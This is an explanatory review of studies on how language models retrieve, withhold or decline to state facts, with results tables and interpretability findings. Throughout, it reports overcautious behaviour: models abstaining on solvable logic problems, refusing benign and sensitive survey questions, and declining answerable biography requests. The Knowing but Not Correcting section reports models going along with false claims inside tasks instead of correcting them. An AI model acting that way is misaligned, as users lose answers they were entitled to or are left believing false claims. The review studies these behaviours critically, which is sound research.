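A model can be certain of a wrong answer it gives in place of one it knows. Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which samples several replies, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, 9–43% of the wrong answers to known questions still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

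Instruction tuning also made Mistral 7B more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the original model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A system that withholds low-confidence answers would still output these wrong answers.

The confident errors also recur across framings. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the confident errors under two realistic framings overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for equally sized random samples of errors. This suggests that the confident errors aren't just noise. However, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that the least confident errors also recur more often than chance predicts, though less often than the most confident ones.

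Some of that paper's examples fit the three-step account of lookup well. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral's instruction-tuned model switched from Scholastic to J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. When asked who wrote the song *The Climb*, Llama switched from the songwriter's surname to Miley Cyrus, who sang it. In both cases, the model seems to have found the right subject but extracted the wrong attribute.

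Other examples are less convincing. Gemma's instruction-tuned model changed its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Gemma's base model changed its term for the number of species in an area from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the better answer. A manual check of 40 errors in *HACK* found only one that was essentially correct, so correct answers counted as errors may be rare overall. They are probably more common among the confident errors, because a model would likely give a second correct answer with high confidence.

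*HACK* also tests whether its "known" label reflects a real difference inside the model. It computes the average difference between internal activations for correct and wrong answers, then adds it to 48 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) while the model answers. This technique, called steering, supplies no new facts. It corrected 13–21% of the wrong answers to known questions but only 5–7% of those to questions the model had never answered correctly, which suggests that the label does reflect such a difference. But most of the wrong answers to known questions stayed wrong, so the result explains little about why the model failed to state those facts.

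### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A model could also get the relation wrong because it has learned to infer the relation from a sentence's grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their main example, a model that answers this question with "France" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but follows the same template.

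To create such a link deliberately, they took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and wrote each type of fact in its own vaguely worded sentence pattern. A country fact, for instance, might read that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these sentences.

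The instruction-tuned models completed 92–94% of the test sentences correctly when the sentences used the pattern from training, but only 40–51% when the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from another subject area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had the biggest drop, from 94% to 40%. Accuracy stayed at 90–93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, which they take as evidence that syntax can override meaning.

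But the vague wording complicates that conclusion. If a sentence mentions only an "association", only its form indicates whether the model should name Paris's country or something else. During training, the form came to stand for the relation, so changing the form in effect asks a different question. It isn't surprising, then, that the model gives a different answer or that opposites hardly matter. The experiment shows that a model can learn to take the relation from sentence form, but not that form would prevail over a clear phrase such as "is located in".

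The part-of-speech pattern alone was not enough either. When the researchers kept it but filled it with random words, accuracy fell to 13–24%, so the models must also have relied on the actual words, or at least on the sentence being fluent.

To test released models, Shaib and colleagues took patterns from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-tuning tasks, and swapped them between tasks. With synonyms in place of the original words, using another task's pattern lowered OLMo 2 7B's accuracy from 85% to 48% at judging the sentiment of tweets, and from 61% to 46% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 4 Maverick barely changed on the second task, going from 84% to 81%. Its results on tweets were erratic, with a score of 83% for random words but 33% for synonyms. The researchers also report signs of the effect in GPT-4o.

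None of these tests of released models involves recalling a fact. They make it plausible that an oddly constructed question could lead a model to the wrong kind of answer, but nobody has yet shown how often this happens with ordinary factual questions.

### False premises inside routine tasks

A model can also leave out a fact because the prompt asks for something else. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false claims and presented each to eight models, once alone and once within a routine task. The task prompt included some background, an output specification and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each reply corrected the claim or went along with it.

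The researchers call the second outcome correction suppression. They calculate its rate from only the claims that a model corrected when they stood alone:

| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected inside a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
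| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

How often a model corrects false claims presented alone does not predict these rates. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B each corrected 96.3% of the isolated claims, but GPT-5.1 left almost twice as many uncorrected as Llama did when the claims appeared inside a task.

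Two features of the design probably raise the figures. The researchers prepared up to ten task framings for each claim and report that the median number of attempts needed to trigger suppression ranged from one to four across the models. The rates therefore seem to count a claim as suppressed if any framing succeeded, so a user who makes a single request would encounter suppression less often. The prompts also include an instruction against comments, and following it can lead a model to leave the fact out. Without a separate figure for tasks that lack this instruction, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from following it.

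### Does the knowledge remain?

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model still detects an error when it fails to correct it. They examined 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when the claims appeared alone but accepted when they appeared inside a task. The hidden states at the claim's tokens were nearly identical in the two conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that they point in the same direction). The model's perplexity on the claim, which measures how improbable the words are under the model, also had a correlation of 0.96 between the two conditions.

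These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The same words often produce similar hidden states in different prompts, whether or not those states encode that a claim is false. A correlation also stays high if the task lowers the perplexity of every claim by a similar proportion. A false sentence can also be improbable just because it contains rare words. A more direct test would compare each false claim with a true version, both with and without the task, and check whether the difference between them remains when the task is present.

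The researchers also propose an explanation for why the model doesn't correct the claim. In layers 3–11, the last token gave the claim only about 0.6 times as much attention inside a task as when the claim stood alone, but in layers 19–27 it gave the claim 2–2.3 times as much. In layers 11–23, the last token's hidden states separated most clearly according to whether the model would correct the claim. The proposed explanation is that the task draws attention away from the claim in the early layers, and the reply is already determined by the time attention returns. But a task also adds many tokens that compete for attention, so some of the early drop may reflect a longer prompt.

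Steering provides better evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between the last token's hidden states in the two conditions and added it to a middle layer while the model wrote its reply. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the correction rate inside tasks from 0% to 58.2%. Because they added the same vector for every claim, the knowledge of what was wrong with each one must have come from the model. However, this result alone doesn't rule out that steering made the model object more to all claims, including true ones.

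### Failed lookup or a withheld answer

A model that accepts a false date in a document may have failed to retrieve the right date, or may have retrieved it but left it out of the summary the user asked for.

A model can be highly confident in its output both when it extracts an author after being asked for a publisher and when it follows an instruction to withhold comments, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases.

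The probability of the correct answer when the model commits to a reply is more informative about whether lookup succeeded. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures this in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In 16–47% of the instruction-tuned models' false answers, the correct answer already had substantial probability, so lookup had at least partly succeeded. This share rose with model size. A low probability is harder to interpret because it could reflect either failed lookup or a strong tendency to say something else. Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of other possible answers, rather than with that of "I don't know", helps in that case.

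An experimenter can also keep the original wording and then ask for the fact directly. For example, a prompt could give a task containing a false claim, then ask whether the claim is true. If the model corrects the claim, the task did not stop it from retrieving the fact. The question needs to be neutral, because hinting at an error may lead the model to object to true claims too.

Researchers can transfer hidden states between prompts to find which step of lookup failed. Geva and colleagues showed that this kind of intervention works in GPT-2, where replacing a subject's hidden states with those from early layers reduced successful extraction by up to 50%. Researchers could similarly take the subject's hidden states from a prompt that succeeds and insert them into one that fails. If the model then answers correctly, the framing had disrupted how it gathered information about the subject.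 If it doesn't, the problem is probably in how the model processes the relation, extracts the answer or selects a reply.

By these standards, correction suppression looks mostly like withholding, because the models correct the same claims when asked and steering restores many of the missing corrections. The synthetic experiment on syntax looks like failed lookup, because changing the sentence pattern changes which relation the model retrieves. The wrong answers in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* could be a mixture of the two. Some, such as naming an author instead of a publisher, resemble a failure to extract the right attribute. Encouraging the model to answer would not help with those, because it has already answered.

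## How instruction tuning makes models decline to answer

Instruction tuning teaches a model to fulfil some requests and decline others. Developers include prompts in the training data whose target reply is "I don't know" or "I can't help with that", and the model also learns to decline questions that no example covered.

In instruction fine-tuning, training raises the probability of each token in the target reply. For a target token $t$ with probability $P_t$, training reduces the quantity $-\ln P_t$, whose slope with respect to each logit is

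$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P_t)}{\partial z_i} = P_i - \mathbb{1}[i = t]$$

The last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the first token of "I don't know" a probability of 0.1, the slope is −0.9, so training pushes that token's logit up strongly and the others down. Training does this by changing weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the token also becomes more probable after other prompts that the model processes similarly. The similarity might be an obscure name in the question, or something superficial, such as an answer option labelled "Unknown".

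The training loss depends on the target response but not on the reason for it. Nobody knows what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday, while the name of the drummer on an obscure album is merely hard to recall. If the target for both questions is "I don't know", training makes the model more likely to give that answer to both. The person who wrote the target usually can't tell whether the model's weights encode the drummer's name. If the weights do encode it, the example trains the model to withhold the name.

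Rewards don't separate the two cases either. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that would answer correctly with probability $p$ earns more on average by answering when

$$p - c(1-p) > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The model then scores better by abstaining both on a question that nobody can answer and on one that it gets right 40% of the time.

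Refusals generalize in a similar way. When raters prefer a cautious reply to a sensitive question, preference fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reply cautiously to other questions on the topic, even when its weights encode the answer.

### Adding "Unknown" to a true/false question

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that this kind of training leads models to abstain on problems they can solve. They gave three models 500 logic problems from FLD, which uses artificial facts and deductions of up to 20 steps, and 500 from FOLIO, which uses premises in ordinary English. Half of the conclusions were true and half were false. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then tried again with "Unknown" (or "Uncertain", for FOLIO) as a third option.

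| Model | Problems | Correct, two options | Correct, three options | Abstained | Correct among attempts, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
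| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

The extra option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, all of which had a definite answer. The researchers call this abstention inflation. However, accuracy among attempted problems (the last column, calculated from the two before it) rose in every row, from about 79% to 91% overall, and wrong answers fell from about 21% of all replies to 6%.

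They were also selective in choosing "Unknown". On problems whose premises leave the conclusion open, they chose it 85.1% of the time. On the solvable FLD problems, they chose it more often as the number of steps grew, although the rate could exceed 20% even for problems with one to three steps.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". This changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One reply included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers infer that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But the question in the instruction was still whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and the options were then listed as True, False and Cerulean, so it was easy to work out what "Cerulean" stood for. A better test would remove "undetermined"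 from the instruction as well.

The researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult or because the information was insufficient for any answer. The models chose insufficient information for 94.6–100% of the abstentions, even though every problem had an answer. A model may simply be repeating its earlier judgment, since the option it had just picked means "undetermined". Even so, the result is a good reason not to trust a model's own explanation of an abstention.

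### Correcting for lucky guesses

To see how many of the abstentions concealed an answer, Ling and colleagues returned to the problems on which the models had abstained and required them to choose "True" or "False". The models got about 66% right. Guessing alone would give 50%, so the share they could solve must be smaller than 66%. Let $\alpha$ be that share, and assume that the models guess on the rest:

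$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = 2P(\text{correct}) - 1$$

With 66% correct, $\alpha$ is about 32%, so by this estimate the models could solve roughly a third of the problems they had abstained on. Across the six combinations of model and collection, rerun accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, which gives values of $\alpha$ from 5% to 67%.

The researchers call 32% a lower bound, but it could easily be too high, because the rerun prompt included the model's first attempt, an instruction to pay more attention and a hint that the problem could be solved by reasoning.

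The original results are enough to estimate $\alpha$ without the hint. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. If their accuracy on the remaining problems didn't change, they had previously answered 19.8/34.5, or about 57%, of the problems they abstained on correctly. The same correction then gives an $\alpha$ of about 15%.

It also matters whether a guess has a 50% chance of being right. In one of the paper's examples, the premises say that Jack is "either a human or a phone", and the conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises don't force Jack to be an iPhone, and it chose "Uncertain". With only two options it chose "False", the correct label. Ling and colleagues present this as a known answer that the model withheld, but its reasoning showed only that the conclusion didn't follow, not that it was false.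 Proving it false requires reading "either... or" to mean that Jack can't be both. When "Uncertain" isn't available, "False" is a natural choice for anything the model can't prove. If more than half of the problems it abstained on were false, this habit alone would score above 50%. Separate rerun scores for true and false problems would show how much it contributed.

GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD show why the correction matters. With two options, the model answered 61.9% of the true/false problems correctly, which implies that it could solve only about 24% of them and was guessing on the other 76%. Abstaining on 69.4% therefore looks reasonable, although the researchers cite this rate, which is higher than the model's two-option accuracy, as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty. On the rerun, the model got just 52.5% right.

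### Comparing base and tuned models

If instruction tuning causes the extra abstentions, base models should abstain less. Ling and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, E2B and E4B, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each percentage point of added accuracy came with 0.8–1.5 points of added abstention. In the two larger sizes, 26B-A4B and 31B, tuning still improved accuracy, but the base and tuned models abstained at nearly the same rate.

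The researchers conclude that tuning causes the effect and that greater size reduces it. However, as the models got larger, the gap closed both because the tuned models abstained less and because the base models abstained more. Tuning therefore can't be the only source of these abstentions. Large base models may choose "Unknown" more often because they are better at following a prompt with three options.

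A second comparison used three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state of the last prompt token after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They measured the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" against the other two answers, with and without the third option in the prompt.

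Most of the change appeared in the last eight of 33 layers. By the final layer, offering the option had raised the log-odds by 11.7 in the model trained on example replies (a roughly 120,000-fold increase in the odds), 5.4 in the base model (220-fold) and 0.6 in the reinforcement learning model (1.8-fold). Some increase is unsurprising, since listing a new answer in a prompt makes that answer more likely. But the difference between the versions suggests that training on example replies strengthens the response to the option.

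Ling and colleagues also describe the change as a late override of a correct answer that the middle layers still hold. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tracked the probability of "UNKNOWN" rather than whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer, and they acknowledge that the claim is an inference. The measurements also barely distinguished problems on which the model abstained from those it got wrong without the option to abstain.

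The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. On the problems where the models abstained, a separate classifier judged that 40.6% of the reasoning traces pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, a nearly even split.

The idea that tuning leads models to confuse unanswerable questions with difficult ones is also an inference. The researchers point out that training examples of both kinds end in the same abstention and get the same signal, but they didn't test the idea by varying the training data.

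### Why the result may not carry over to facts

The effect almost vanished on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four such tests, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. On the three tests that rely most on knowledge (school science, medicine and a mixture of academic subjects), the models chose "Unknown" for 0.2–2.5% of the questions.

Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of the questions right on LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, yet it chose "Unknown" for just 5.6% of them. The prompts may explain more, because the researchers added the extra option to both formats but changed the instruction to mention "undetermined" only for the true/false problems. "Undetermined" can also be the correct answer to a logic problem, whereas a medical exam question normally has a definite answer.

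Multiple-choice questions test recognition, so these results are weak evidence about open questions such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The models may also be atypical, because Ling and colleagues used versions hosted by a partner company and report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### Refusing sensitive questions

Some survey questions, unlike logic problems, touch on topics that developers train models to avoid. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) studied such topics using 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 as sensitive, including ones about homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, including ones about the importance of family. They put the questions to 26 models in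 English and in local languages. Some prompts asked the model to imagine being a person from the country, and others asked how an average person there would respond.

The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it gave no number on the survey's scale, so the figures may include abstentions such as "I don't have data on this".

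A small language model labelled the refusals, but when people checked 500 of them, 27.2% actually contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Correcting for this across the dataset reduced the average gap between sensitive and benign questions from 7.3 to 6.2 points. Both averages cover all 26 models, including the base models. The gap therefore seems real, though the rates for individual models are less reliable.

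OLMo 3 32B is an example of how refusals change during training. The score in the last column measures how close the model's answers were to the survey averages, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
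| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after instruction fine-tuning, but the answers the model still gave were no less accurate. The base model's 20.5% rate does not fit this pattern, but base models often fail to produce a usable answer for reasons unrelated to how sensitive the question is. Zahraei and colleagues found that some base models gave many non-answers without the usual gap between sensitive and benign questions.

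Larger models weren't consistently more or less willing to answer. Among 17 tuned models of known size, the correlation between size and the gap was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. The tuned 32B version of OLMo 3 had a gap of 25.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the 7B version. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, so tuning doesn't always produce a large gap.

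### What a refusing model would have answered

The researchers also estimated the answer behind each refusal. They took the first-token probabilities of the numbers on the survey's scale, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed their average $\hat{y}$. They then compared it with the country's survey average $y$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

For example, Jordanians averaged 3.0 on a four-point scale when asked whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Suppose a model refuses, but its rescaled probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Then $\hat{y}$ is 2.9 and the score is about 0.97.

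On sensitive questions, the estimates behind refusals scored 0.718, while the models' answers scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks an accurate answer, an effect they call the alignment veto. But this compares an average over several options with a single chosen number. A fairer test used the same estimate for both refused and answered replies to each question. The refused replies scored 0.025 higher, a small but statistically significant difference ($p = 0.025$).

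This advantage is fragile. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed one model's score on a question by 0.147 on average. The difference in average scores also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the full distribution of probabilities still matched the survey responses somewhat better for refusals. The estimates contained only weak information about the country named in the prompt. A model could match the survey fairly well using general information about the region.

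Changing the prompt provides more direct evidence. Models refused 24.1% of sensitive questions when asked in English to imagine being from a particular country, but 17.6% when asked about an average person there. In one example, a tuned model refused to say, as a Qatari, whether it would support a woman as head of government. When asked how an average Qatari would respond, it gave the survey's average answer. The researchers could also switch refusals on and off by altering activations inside a model, which supports the idea that refusal works partly by blocking the output.

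Survey opinions still differ from ordinary facts. Qataris disagree with one another, so there is no single correct answer when the model is told to respond as one of them. Their average response is a fact about Qatar, but the model is asked for it only when the question is about an average person. The scoring also gives partial credit, whereas a date that is off by a year is wrong. On a four-point scale with an average of 3.0, a noncommittal 2.5 scores 0.83. These results make it plausible that tuning can suppress knowledge on sensitive topics, but they don't show how often it suppresses facts.

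### When declining is the right answer

Models also answer many questions that they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner doesn't state the dog's weight, so any definite dose would be a guess.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definitive answer, so a reply that asks for the dog's weight would count. The researchers tested 20 models from 2025 and earlier. The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but struggled with most other types. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

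Training for reasoning made the problem worse. Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

The effect of training also depended on the stage and the type of question. In the Tülu 3 models, instruction and preference fine-tuning mostly improved abstention, but instruction fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made the models abstain less. Zahraei and colleagues report that in both the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, the gap in refusals between sensitive and benign questions grew at every stage. A model can therefore become both more willing to guess and more reluctant to discuss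 sensitive topics, and a single overall rate of declining would not show either change.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt describing when to abstain. It increased correct abstentions without causing many unnecessary ones. The prompt is useful in practice, but it doesn't give a model new information about whether it can recall a particular fact.

### Training models to answer only what they know

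Several methods try to tie abstention to what a model knows. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which builds training examples around the apparent limits of a model's knowledge, and TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. The threshold formula predicts this, since a larger $r$ means the model must be more likely to be right for answering to be worthwhile.

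*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) changes the example replies instead. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Another model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains.

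Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the original replies and on the rewritten ones, then asked each version for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. With the rewritten replies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model declined to write about 252 people, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, so it became more reliable mainly by saying less. They report that the additional abstentions almost always concerned people or things about which the version trained on the original replies had made false claims.

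The best evidence here on how the habit forms comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. Each version's training data contained 302 abstentions and 1,777 answers, and only the factual claims in the answers differed.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Claims supported |
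|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only the version whose training answers stayed within the base model's knowledge learned to abstain often. Training on answers full of unknown facts apparently teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The training answers also contained fewer claims when none were known (12.6 on average, against 16.5), but this seems unlikely to explain the difference between 4 and 214 abstentions.

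Later training can have a similar effect. When Becker and colleagues tested the official OLMo 3 7B models on the same biographies, the model declined 9 after instruction fine-tuning, 200 after preference fine-tuning and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. Unlike the logic problems and surveys, the biographies are an open test of factual knowledge.

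The more cautious models also decline questions that have answers. In one test, half of the questions were ordinary and half contained an invented concept. Qwen3 4B trained with Recall Rewrite declined 79.1% of the questions with invented concepts, up from 50.7% with ordinary training. The published precision figures imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. The model may not have known all of those answers, but if it could recall some of them, the training had taught it to withhold facts.

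## Where answering and withholding compete inside the network

An instruction-tuned model that has learned to abstain can still recall facts, so the same question can push it toward both an answer and "I don't know". Which response it gives depends on many small contributions to the next token's logits. Researchers have traced some of these by giving models prompts that forbid the correct word, name an unfamiliar person, or contain a false statement.

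### Forbidding the correct word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, asked Llama 2 chat models to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In the system prompt, they told the model to answer truthfully in one word, but never to use a particular word. If the forbidden word is "Florida", the model can still answer "California". If it is "California", the model can't follow both instructions, and it often gives a false answer.

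In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the correct word cut the odds that the model would produce it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The researchers had kept only facts that the model otherwise completed correctly more than half the time and for which the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well such bans work in general, but the model can recall every fact in the set, and the wording leads it to withhold each one.

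To find the parts responsible, the researchers treated the last token's final hidden state as a sum, $\sum_i r_i$, which in this model has 1,057 terms: the token's initial embedding and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLPs.

They measured each component's importance with activation patching, which transfers internal values from one prompt to another. The two prompts differed only in the forbidden word. If $L$ is the log-odds of the correct answer, the effect of component $i$ is

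$$\Delta_i = L\Big(r_i^{\text{ban}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{free}}\Big) - L\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{free}}\Big)$$

where "ban" marks values from the prompt that forbids the correct word and "free" marks values from the prompt that forbids a different one. Log-odds suit this purpose because even a large change in a logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

The most important head cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of only about 2.3. Patching in the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 MLPs) suppressed the answer as strongly as patching in all 1,057. Matching the full effect took 36 components in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model, although both models have more components in total.

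These numbers leave out some of the components involved. Some of the remaining components add to the suppression and others oppose it, so their effects cancel. The method also measures only what each component contributes directly to the final prediction, so it misses components that process the instruction earlier and pass the result on.

### Why no single algorithm emerged

Some heads enforce the ban roughly by finding the forbidden word and lowering its logit. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. These ten heads also tend to lower the logit of whatever word they attend to.

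Heads that attend more to the forbidden word do not always have more effect on the answer. The top head gave the word 57% of its attention, but another head among the top 12 components gave it 0.04%. A third head attended to the word more than that and tended to suppress more strongly, yet it had almost no effect on the answer. The top heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, so their behaviour seems to depend on both the instruction and the answer the model would otherwise give. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out how even one head selects the word it attends to.

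The researchers did find a harmless phrase that triggers the suppressing heads by mistake, so that the model withholds a fact it is free to state. One of these heads tends to attend to "California" even when the word is allowed. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7B model completed the Golden Gate sentence correctly with a probability of 96.3%. When the system prompt described the assistant as being "from California", this fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. Restoring the original outputs of the top three suppressing heads raised the probability to 59.9%, and restoring four MLPs as well raised it to 94.3%, so these seven components accounted for nearly all of the effect.

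The suppression also helps predict which false answer the model gives. Suppose its four most probable answers are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". If the prompt forbids "Football", the model usually answers "Tennis", because the heads also lower the logits of words that resemble the forbidden one. Someone who saw only "Tennis" might conclude that the model didn't know the sport.

### Abstaining by default

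The forbidden-word prompt demands a one-word answer, so it reveals little about abstention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how abstentions arise in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs to find features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they tested their conclusions by changing the features' strength in the original.

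The main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the second case, sport-related features favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to the chat format in general activate this group, which suggests that the model abstains by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

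If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate others that indicate a known person or known answer. These "known" features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The earlier worked example can illustrate this circuit. Let $k$ be the strength of the "known" features, from 0 to 1, and suppose that "answer" has a logit of 2 and "withhold" has a logit of $4 - 5k$. At temperature 1,

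$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2 - 5k}}$$

The chance of an answer is 0.12 with no recognition ($k = 0$), 0.62 with partial recognition ($k = 0.5$), and 0.95 with full recognition ($k = 1$). These numbers are invented, but they show how a half-familiar name could make the model more likely to answer than not. The formula does not account for whether the model can recall the specific fact the user wants.

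### When a familiar name and a known fact come apart

The circuit works well if the model recognises the names it can recall facts about and no others. Otherwise it can fail in two ways.

| Can the model recall the fact? | Does it recognise the name? | Likely reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Michael Jordan's sport |
| No | No | Abstention | Michael Batkin's sport |
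| No | Yes | Invention | A paper by Andrej Karpathy |
| Yes | No | Withheld fact | Jordan's sport, with "known answer" features suppressed |

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited these features, the model abstained. Karpathy's name had apparently switched off abstention even though the model had not retrieved a correct title.

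The evidence for the opposite error, withholding a known fact, is weaker. Suppressing the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Jordan sometimes led it to output words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. This shows that the circuit can cause the error, but the researchers produced it by intervening and did not trace a case in which an ordinary question led to it.

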